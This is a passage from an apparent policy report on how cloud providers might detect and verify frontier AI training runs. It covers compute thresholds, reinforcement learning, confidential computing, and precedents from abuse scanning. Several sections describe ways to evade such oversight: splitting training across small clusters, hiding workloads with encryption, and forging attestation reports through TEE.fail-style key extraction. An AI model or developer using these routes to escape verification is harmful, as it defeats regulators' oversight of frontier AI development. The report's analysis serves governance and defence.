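Scher and Thiergart advise a verifier to assume that apparently separate customers may be working together, either in sequence or at the same time. A single provider can add up the use of related accounts if its identity checks are good enough to connect them. To do the same across providers, companies would have to share customer information. Heim and colleagues recognise that this would raise antitrust and confidentiality problems.

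Training across many small clusters is technically harder, but better methods could make it practical. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet companies to look for suspicious data transfers. Reducing the permitted size would bring more ordinary customers under monitoring.

### Reinforcement learning

The signals described by Heim and colleagues best fit pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. They treated reinforcement learning as one way of refining the model afterwards, usually with much less data.

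Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of new abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the evaluations did not all use the same settings, but they suggest that a provider watching only for pre-training would miss much of the training that makes a model capable.

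In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts requires the same kind of computation as answering users, and can run on different machines from those that adjust the weights. A cluster used for reinforcement learning may therefore look partly like a training run and partly like a busy chatbot, even when the tenant isn't trying to disguise the work.

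Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training and Kimpson two, but none was reinforcement learning, so these recent experiments give little evidence of how well classifiers would handle it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and serving may become harder to separate as the two converge. Until someone tests classifiers on reinforcement learning, a provider that sees what looks like a model serving users should check whether the cluster has enough outside traffic to account for those users.

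### Falling compute needs

Training with less compute undermines the second condition in *The Closing Window*, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier.

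In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Nesov thinks the implications depend on how many operations the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the developers knows.

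Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

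With the change, a cloud provider would have to look for much smaller orders. About 3,800 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, for roughly $41 million. A cluster of that size is still more than seven times the 512-chip self-service limit, so the provider would probably have negotiated the order. But many more customers rent clusters this large, and the hardware filter would remove fewer of the tenants that a classifier might wrongly flag.

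Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations may become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that pace, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ about 15 months from now.

Growth in the number of large models puts pressure on regulators to raise the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. A higher threshold covers fewer models but misses more of the efficient ones.

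Heim and Koessler (2024) offer a partial solution in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They see a threshold as a first filter that prompts notification and closer examination, and they want regulators to update it and combine it with other measures. Anthropic's proposal similarly applies the lower threshold only to large developers. A provider could likewise give more attention to a 4,000-chip order from an established AI company, or from a new company with no obvious source of money, than to one from a weather service.

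### Scale and type, but not capability

If the hypothetical tenant is training a frontier model, the provider might learn that the tenant used up to 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, that its machines worked together for most of the 90 days, and that their behaviour fits training better than serving. With access to the precision counters, the provider might also learn that the work does not look like ordinary scientific simulation. It could then ask the tenant to explain these findings.

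A provider that estimated a tenant's training compute from billing and telemetry would not learn what the model can do. Two developers can use the same number of operations and produce models of very different ability, depending on their algorithms, data and use of reinforcement learning. Someone has to test the finished model to measure its ability.

The model's purpose is equally hard to infer from billing and telemetry. A company training a model to design medicines and one training a model to design toxins could rent identical clusters and produce identical power readings. The tenant's identity and its answers to questions are better evidence of its intentions than telemetry, though a tenant can lie about both.

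Telemetry also gives the provider almost no information about safety testing. To test a model, a developer asks it questions or sets it tasks, and from outside this looks like any other use of the model. The developer may also run the tests on its own machines or with another provider, so the lack of any sign of testing on a cluster is not evidence that the developer skipped it.

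## Dealing with encrypted and confidential workloads

An investigator can learn little about a model's abilities or purpose from telemetry, and so may want to read the tenant's code and data. Even a provider with a legal right to read them may find them encrypted. Encryption prevents the provider from reading them only if the provider lacks the key, and many customers leave the key with the provider.

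### Who holds the keys

Customers and providers can encrypt data at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use while a chip is processing it.

Providers typically encrypt disks automatically and manage the keys themselves. That protects the customer if someone steals a disk, but the provider's own systems can still decrypt the files. A customer gets more control by creating a key in the provider's key-management service and deciding who may use it, though the provider still runs the service. To prevent the provider from reading its files, the customer has to encrypt them before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere.

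AWS encrypts all traffic between its Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres. On some machine types, its hardware also encrypts traffic between a customer's machines, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. Because AWS's equipment does the encrypting, this mainly protects against outsiders who tap the cables. A customer that wants to hide its traffic from AWS has to encrypt it in its own software.

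Data in use are the hardest to protect, because training software has to decrypt a dataset before learning from it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that prompts and model weights ordinarily sit unencrypted in a server's memory, where anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. The tenant's keys are often in the same memory. Chip makers developed confidential computing to protect data during use.

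### Confidential computing step by step

1. **Isolated memory.** The server's main processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), in this case a virtual machine whose memory it encrypts with keys that the provider's software never holds. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. **Encrypted links.** The AI chip, or GPU, starts in a confidential mode. The hardware then encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU and, on recent systems, between GPUs in the same server.
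3. **Attestation.** The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report. The processor's report identifies the software that the machine loaded at launch. The signatures trace back to the chip makers, so the tenant can check them without trusting the provider.
4. **Key release.** The tenant keeps its dataset and weights encrypted until the reports pass its checks. Its key server then sends the decryption key into the protected machine.

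The TEE protects data only while they are inside it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that data leaving the protected memory depend on ordinary software encryption. A tenant that saved an unencrypted checkpoint to the provider's storage would lose the TEE's protection for that checkpoint. Attestation shows only which code the machine loaded, and that code could still be faulty or malicious.

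### What AWS, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia promise

AWS's main promise is that its Nitro system is designed so that nobody can log in to the host machines or read a customer's memory. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, AWS engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a subtle fault on the machine where it occurred and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. The design covers every Nitro machine automatically, and AWS says it extends to data that customers send to a GPU.

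A tenant cannot confirm most of this for itself. It relies on the contractual commitment in AWS's service terms and on the statements of outside reviewers. One of them, NCC Group, excluded the Nitro hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines) and firmware from its review. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), AWS launched a new component in 2026, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. Saidi, an AWS vice president, writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. That inspection would still not show a tenant which code was running on its own machine.

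Since 2025 AWS has also let customers attest the software on their machines, but AWS's own hardware produces the attestation report. Wilson, an Amazon engineer, acknowledges that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

Microsoft announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 chip in *Preview* (2023). Su's *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines* later announced their general availability. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google documents a similar service. Both services depend on chips from other companies, whose signatures the tenant can check.

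| Company | Promise | What the tenant can check cryptographically |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | No mechanism for staff to read memory on any Nitro machine | Its own machine's software, through a report from AWS hardware |
| Microsoft | AMD's SEV-SNP shields H100 machines from Azure's host software and operators | Reports that trace back to AMD and Nvidia |
| Google | Intel's TDX isolates H100 machines | Reports that trace back to Intel and Nvidia |
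| Nvidia | Its chips protect training data and weights during use | Whether a GPU is genuine and in confidential mode |

If a government asked AWS to start inspecting workloads, AWS could comply by changing its own design, and the tenant would have to rely on AWS to disclose the change. But on an Azure or Google confidential machine, replacing the protected software should change the attestation report, and the tenant's key server could then withhold the key.

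### Slowdowns and scale

Early tests suggested that confidential computing was far too slow for large training runs. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on four protected GPUs. On average, each training step took 8.68 times as long as without protection. GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, ran 41.6 times slower, and was still three times slower after they tuned the software. Training slowed because the GPUs had to encrypt and verify each of the many small messages they exchanged.

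Asad and Grunseid got much better results in June 2026 on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Well-configured models served users about 1–3% more slowly with protection. Training took 10–13% longer in 16-bit arithmetic and 24% longer in one 8-bit test. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. A 10–13% slowdown would add $43 million to $56 million to the hypothetical tenant's $432 million bill, if the slowdown were the same across a whole cluster.

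This might change at larger scale, because both teams used a single server and the hypothetical tenant has the equivalent of 5,000. GPUs in different servers normally exchange results directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this route, so the data must pass through both servers' main processors. They measured the encrypted path between processor and GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network link can carry. A new standard called TDISP could restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for their system.

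Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware combinations the company has validated for one form of confidential computing. The largest assigns all the GPUs in one server to one virtual machine. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. The company called this the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" in a briefing quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

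*CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that CoreWeave began offering these racks in its cloud by October 2026. Customers may not be able to rent them in confidential mode, however. A run on 40,000 such chips would need 556 racks, and most of the difficulty would be in the connections between them.

No one has therefore publicly demonstrated tenant-verifiable protection at frontier scale. AWS's design already covers clusters of any size, because every Nitro machine has it, but the tenant has to take AWS's word for much of it.

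### What stays visible

Confidential computing conceals the contents of a job, but the provider still knows who rented the machines and can measure them from outside.

| Evidence | Still available? | Effect on the provider's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and stated purpose | Yes | None |
| Chip-hours | Yes | The upper limit on operations still holds |
| Power draw measured outside the machine | Yes | Power-based detection should work, but needs retesting |
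| Timing and volume of traffic between servers | Yes | The provider can still see which machines work together |
| Detailed counters inside the chip | Only if the tenant shares them | The provider loses its best measure of numerical precision |
| Code, data and weights | No | The provider cannot confirm what the job is |

If encryption slowed the hypothetical tenant's training by 10–13%, its estimated compute would fall from about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to between 9.3 × 10²⁵ and 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. A provider should correct for this slowdown before concluding that a tenant has exceeded the threshold.

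Power measurements should remain useful, because confidential mode does not hide a chip's electricity use. Asad and Grunseid found that protected chips drew slightly less power during training because they spent more time waiting for data. Those waits could alter the regular cycle that Kimpson and colleagues look for, so a provider would need new examples from protected machines. Confidential mode would impair Rahman and Tajdari's classifier more, because the classifier uses readings that the provider normally collects through software on the server, and in a confidential machine the GPU's driver runs inside the tenant's protected memory.

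AWS's service terms leave it free to use some of the remaining evidence. AWS (2026) excludes machine names, metadata tags and access permissions from its definition of customer content. It also reserves the right to use measurements from its CloudWatch monitoring service, such as processor use and data transfer, to improve its services. But it promises not to use records identified with a customer's account to compete with that customer's products, which should reassure AI developers who rent from AWS.

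Section 1.3 of the same terms also requires customers to supply information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check their compliance with the agreement. A customer cannot refuse merely because its files are encrypted, but AWS would have to connect the request to a term of the agreement, such as the customer's promise to obey export controls.

### How researchers broke the protections

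The best-known recent attack is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025. They extracted cryptographic keys, in some cases including those that sign attestation reports, from fully updated servers with the latest Intel and AMD protections (The Hacker News, 2025). With the signing keys, an attacker could run an AI workload without protection while the tenant received false reports that it was safe.

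TEE.fail required inexpensive equipment and physical access to the server. Two attacks disclosed a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access but worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the underlying weakness requires changes to the processor, so operators cannot remove it from existing servers with a software update.

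Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a software-only method for extracting the secret that attestation relies on in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. It demonstrates the attack only on Milan, but Nvidia includes Milan among the processors it has validated for confidential computing. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their own internal code, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

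### Why a provider may be less blind than it says

Chip makers generally treat physical attacks as outside what confidential computing is supposed to prevent. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected from such attacks. But the guards work for the provider, so they are little protection against an attack by the provider itself.

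*AMD SEV-SNP* describes a security model that treats the hypervisor's operator as untrusted and the physical host as trusted. The same company usually fills both roles, so a tenant using confidential computing still trusts its provider, but only the people there who have physical access to the machines.

When a provider says it cannot read a protected workload, the safest interpretation is that it cannot do so with its normal tools. None of this research shows that a cloud company has attacked its own customers, and an engineer who did so would expose the company to a serious claim for breach of contract. Secretly tampering with 5,000 servers would also be difficult, but a provider that only wanted to identify the workload might need to compromise just one, because every server in a training run usually has a copy of the code.

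Governments should be careful about having a provider weaken its own hardware to inspect one tenant's workload. Doing so would undermine the protection the provider sells to hospitals and banks. It would also make the provider's attestation reports less credible, and those reports may be a better way to answer the government's questions.

### Proving facts without showing the files

A tenant can use attestation to give the provider information as well as to withhold it. Heim and colleagues suggested that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts that a provider could otherwise learn only by reading their code or data.

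Suppose the tenant really is running a scientific simulation. It could show its program to an independent auditor, who would record the program's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Each server would then produce an attestation report containing that hash. The provider could match the reports to the auditor's record without seeing the program, and could use its billing data to check that the reports covered every server.

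The auditor would have to make sure that the approved program could not load other code later. Otherwise, the tenant could start with a simulation and switch to training. *AIBoMGen*, published in January 2026, describes a working prototype that avoids this problem by not running users' own code. The platform carries out the training itself and signs a record of the inputs, settings and results. The prototype does not yet use secure hardware, so anyone relying on the record has to trust the platform's operator. Also, few frontier developers would accept a platform that doesn't run their code.

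*Attestable Audits* (2025) also demonstrates private safety testing. A TEE loads a model, test questions and the testing program, runs the test, and publishes a result tied to the hashes of all three. A regulator could confirm that a particular model achieved a particular score without receiving the weights or the questions. The prototype ran on CPUs instead of GPUs, which makes it too slow for the largest models.

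Proving facts about a whole training run is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a method in which the developer saves regular checkpoints and a verifier reruns randomly chosen stretches of training to check that each leads from one checkpoint to the next. A dishonest developer could try to fool the verifier with specially prepared data or code. The method fails when the model generates its training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

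Other ideas remain proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that AI chips could issue signed certificates of how much computing they had done and for what type of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a separate security processor that would destroy its secrets if someone opened it. The processor could certify the operations a developer used and the data it trained on, and could show that the developer had not performed certain operations. The same survey covers schemes that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start, but nobody has built a prototype.

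Physical access is a problem here too. A developer with something to hide has a motive to forge certificates, and TEE.fail showed that someone with access to a server may be able to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that more research is needed to make attestation withstand a government with physical access. The risk is lower when the developer rents from an independent company. AWS's terms, for example, require customers to waive any right of physical access to its servers, so a tenant would need AWS's help to tamper with one. A developer that trains in its own data centre could tamper with the machines itself, so a regulator would have to inspect them before relying on their certificates.

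## Borrowing from existing abuse scanning

Cloud companies already scan for some kinds of abuse. They compare some customers' stored photos with known images of child sexual abuse, look for cryptocurrency mining on rented machines, and monitor what customers ask AI models to do. A government that wants providers to look for frontier training could cite these practices as precedents. How much each precedent supports its case depends on what the provider examines, who agreed to the scanning, how certain a match is, and what happens to the customer afterwards.

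### Known abuse images in consumer storage

Google, Microsoft, Dropbox and other companies check consumers' stored files for images of child sexual abuse. Their software calculates a hash of each picture and compares it with the hashes of images that child-protection organisations have verified as abuse. These hashes stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas the hash of a computer program changes with any edit. The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009.

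Users agree to the scanning by accepting the terms of service. They generally cannot turn it off, but they can encrypt files before uploading them or store them elsewhere.

A match with a known image is strong evidence. In 2022 the European Commission cited an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. After a match, the company typically removes the file, closes the account and, as US law requires, reports what it found to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to the police. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, mostly from social media and messaging companies.

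Many of these reports are much less certain than a PhotoDNA match, because companies also use AI classifiers to look for images that nobody has verified. Irish police confirmed 852 of the 4,192 reports that NCMEC sent them in 2020 as child abuse material and classed 471 as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

A false positive can do lasting harm. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's classifier flagged the picture, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

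### Cryptocurrency mining on rented machines

Cryptocurrency mining means repeating a calculation in the hope of earning new coins. Criminals often mine on hijacked cloud accounts, because the account holder gets the bill. When Google launched a detection service in 2022, Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cited a company report in which attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining.

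Google Cloud's service scans the memory of a customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, outside the machine itself. It runs as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that. Each scan collects the names of running applications, the processor time each one uses, hashes of memory pages and details of the machine code. The service compares the hashes with those of known cryptocurrency mining programs and searches memory for patterns such as the constants that a mining calculation needs. The machine keeps running during the scan, and malware inside it has difficulty interfering.

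Google turns the scan on automatically for customers with the Premium tier of its Security Command Center, but they can turn it off. Findings go to the customer's own security console. AWS's GuardDuty, which can flag machines that contact addresses linked to mining, works only for customers who enable it. According to Google's documentation, which gives no error rate, Google's scan has limited coverage of Windows mining software and cannot read its Confidential VMs.

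Cryptomining detection is the closest precedent for workload classification, because the provider identifies what kind of computation a tenant is running. Google even reads the memory that holds the tenant's code and data. But the customer has bought this service, receives the results and usually wants to know about an intruder. The provider also has reasons to stop mining, since hijackers leave unpaid or disputed bills, and Google's and Microsoft's standard terms forbid mining without written approval. A tenant that pays for its own training run has not broken those terms or caused the provider a loss.

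The technique also suits mining better than training. Everyone who mines a particular currency has to perform the same calculation, or the network rejects the result, whereas developers can train a model in many different ways. Google could search memory for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, but would find it on a student's machine as well as on a frontier cluster.

Finding PyTorch on 5,000 servers would still cast doubt on the hypothetical tenant's claim to be doing "scientific simulation", though some simulations also use PyTorch. But the provider might be unable to check for it, because on bare-metal machines the provider normally has no hypervisor beneath the tenant's software, and a tenant using virtual machines could choose confidential ones. If the tenant had not opted in to scanning, reading its memory would also raise the contractual objections to opening customer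 content.

### Prompts sent to managed AI models

Providers monitor managed AI services much more closely than raw machines. Automated classifiers flag prompts that may break the rules, and employees may read some of them. The details depend on the model and the customer's contract.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes the practice for Google's own models and those it hosts for other developers. Microsoft publishes similar information about the models it sells directly through Azure, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers its service for hosted models.

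| Service | What the provider may keep | Review | Can business customers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary models | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Automated, then by employees | Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt from logging by default |
| "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated, then by employees | Only for some models, with the developer's approval |
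| Microsoft's Azure Direct Models | Samples of suspect prompts and answers | By AI, then by employees if necessary | Approved customers can turn off storage and human review |
| Most OpenAI models on AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated | Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 on AWS | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated | No |

Customers who opt out may still be monitored. Microsoft may continue automated review after turning off storage and human review, and may ask a customer to accept human review again if it detects severe or repeated abuse. In a 2025 version of its guidance, Microsoft acknowledged that detection may be less accurate when people do not check the results. None of these companies' documents gives an error rate or the number of prompts that employees read.

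A flag does not usually end the service immediately. Google's staff may ask the customer for an explanation, and Google may suspend or terminate access if the customer does not deal with the problem or if the abuse is severe or repeated. Workload checks could follow the same procedure.

For the most capable models, consent is now more explicit and opting out is harder. At Google, a project can use Advanced AI models only after someone with authority to bind the customer has accepted an addendum. AWS blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 until the customer chooses a setting that shares its data with the models' developer.

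The technology news site The Stack reported that Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement put off some enterprise customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's systems can still check it for misuse. Anthropic planned to phase in the option from autumn 2026.

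OpenAI has tested another approach, called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, and that OpenAI does not have to retain the customer's data.

A cloud provider could adapt these designs for raw machines. The tenant would keep detailed job logs in its own account, a program both parties had agreed on would analyse them, and the provider would receive only a conclusion such as "consistent with the declared simulation". The provider would still need attestation or an audit to detect false entries in the logs.

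Persuading tenants to accept such a scheme would be harder. A company that wants Claude Fable 5 has to accept Anthropic's conditions or use a different model. A frontier developer renting 40,000 chips can negotiate with several cloud companies, and OpenAI has already used its bargaining power to restrict what CoreWeave may measure.

### Apple's abandoned plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos for known abuse images on users' iPhones, before the phones uploaded them to its iCloud storage service. Apple had designed the system to reveal as little as possible:

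1. The phone would calculate a hash of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of known abuse images, without learning whether the photo matched.
2. It would attach an encrypted record of the result to the upload.
3. Apple would be able to decrypt the records of matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
4. An employee would then review those photos, and if they showed abuse Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

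Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It could reach that figure because it required 30 matches, so a single false match would reveal nothing.

The plan still provoked strong opposition. Apple would be using customers' own phones to search for evidence against them, and critics feared that governments would demand that Apple add other material, such as political images, to the list. Within two weeks, researchers had also produced pairs of different images with the same hash. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that this kind of scanning amounted to bulk interception spread across every device, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) recounts. Apple paused the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning stored data could create new openings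 for hackers and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

Apple's experience suggests that accuracy alone may not make monitoring acceptable. Opponents of its scanning tool objected that somebody could later redirect it. A program that classifies workloads inside a tenant's machines would face the same objection, because a provider could update it to look for something else. A power meter outside the machines is harder to put to other uses, although detailed readings can reveal more than whether a job is training.

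### The EU's temporary exemption

European law treats voluntary scanning of private messages as an exception that needs its own legislation. In December 2020, webmail and messaging services came under the EU's ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 so that these services could keep scanning for child sexual abuse, and later extended it. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and national governments could not agree on another extension in time.

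They agreed on a replacement in July, and the governments approved it on the 23rd (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026). The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), still in force in December 2026, sets strict conditions on scanning. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, and tools that scan text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a message means. Companies generally must assess the risks and consult a data-protection regulator before using a technology. They must also tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain. A person must confirm any newly discovered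 image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

Companies must also publish each year how much data they process and their error rates. The first reports under the new rules are due in early 2027.

Negotiations on a permanent law continue. The Commission's original 2022 proposal would have allowed authorities to order scanning, including of encrypted messages. In November 2025 the governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The negotiators have since provisionally excluded encrypted content altogether.

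The governments and the Parliament still disagree about who may be searched and for what. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. The Parliament wants searches limited to known images and to specific users. It also insists on a judge's approval, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, was still urging Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to reach agreement without delay, O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

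A cloud company could not use the exemption to check for frontier training, because it covers only messaging and similar services, and only to combat child sexual abuse. A law on workload checks could still borrow its requirements for human confirmation, a complaints procedure and published error rates. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to copy the exclusion for encryption. If they exempted confidential computing in the same way, a tenant could avoid code inspection by renting confidential machines.

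### How closely frontier training fits

| Practice | Material examined | Who agreed? | Certainty of a match | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-image matching | Stored photos and videos | Users, through standard terms | Very high for known images | Account closure and a report |
| Google's mining detection | Memory of virtual machines | Customers with the security service | Depends on known signatures; no published error rate | Alert to the customer |
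| AI abuse monitoring | Prompts and often answers | Businesses, through general or model-specific terms | A classifier's judgement; no published error rate | Questions, then possible suspension |
| Check for frontier training | Billing and telemetry, or possibly code | Few tenants have clearly agreed | About 98% accuracy in small tests | No settled practice |

Cloud providers already examine what their customers are doing when this protects their service or enforces their terms, as in cryptocurrency mining detection and AI abuse monitoring. Customers accept it when they benefit or have no good alternative. Both practices show that a provider can design a check in advance, describe it publicly and limit what its staff may see.

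Matching files against known abuse images is a much weaker precedent. Those images are illegal no matter who stores them, and someone has verified each one before the search begins. Training a large model is usually lawful, and no database could contain the signature of a model that does not yet exist. A provider looking for frontier training therefore has to rely on a classifier and then find out whether the tenant has done anything wrong.

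Rahman and Tajdari's workload classifier is far less accurate than existing photo scanners. At its false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a photo scanner would wrongly flag about 31 million of every billion innocent pictures. A higher rate can be acceptable for a workload classifier because it would examine far fewer customers than a photo scanner does.

### Checking only the largest tenants

Supporters of workload checks can reply that the checks could be limited to the few hundred tenants with the largest clusters. Those tenants are mostly companies with lawyers and can negotiate the terms, and the provider could tell each of them exactly what it measures. Photo scanning, by contrast, affects hundreds of millions of people who have little choice about it.

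This is a good argument for checking identity, bills and cluster power readings. The recitals to the EU exemption also support a narrower approach, because they single out general and indiscriminate monitoring of all users as an interference with confidentiality.

The argument is much weaker for a search of customer files, because one large customer's datasets and chatbot logs may hold information about millions of people. Counting that as a search of one customer would leave out most of the intrusion.

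A size threshold is also less targeted than the searches the European Parliament wants. The Parliament would limit scanning to specific users and require a judge's permission, whereas a rule for every tenant above a certain size would include companies that nobody suspects. Banks similarly apply extra checks to risky clients, but those checks consist mainly of questions and records.

The group of monitored tenants might also grow. A regulator could have sound technical reasons to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, but the change could bring many ordinary businesses and research groups into a system it had justified as a check on a few very large companies. Lawmakers could guard against this by writing the permitted measurements into the statute and requiring a new vote to extend them to smaller tenants.

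## Investigating a suspected breach without opening customer data: Microsoft and the Israeli military

Abuse scanning covers many customers, most of them not under suspicion. A provider may also have to investigate an accusation against one customer. Microsoft faced this in 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft decided not to open the customer's files. It relied on its own business records and found enough evidence in them to disable some of the services.

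### A first review that found nothing

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Internal Microsoft data that its reporters had seen showed heavy use of AI translation and several Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, according to a later AP story that SecurityWeek published as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

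Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services that other companies supplied. It did not warn that it might also be missing something on its own cloud, Azure, where the next allegation arose.

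### The Guardian's report

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with Local Call and +972 Magazine, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.

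The magazine equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, or roughly 58 megabytes an hour. That conversion assumes the files are audio, but the same amount of storage could hold drone footage or office backups. The journalists also could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. They relied on intelligence sources, who described the files as intercepted calls. Three of those sources said the army had used the collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

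Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. This statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

### What the second review found

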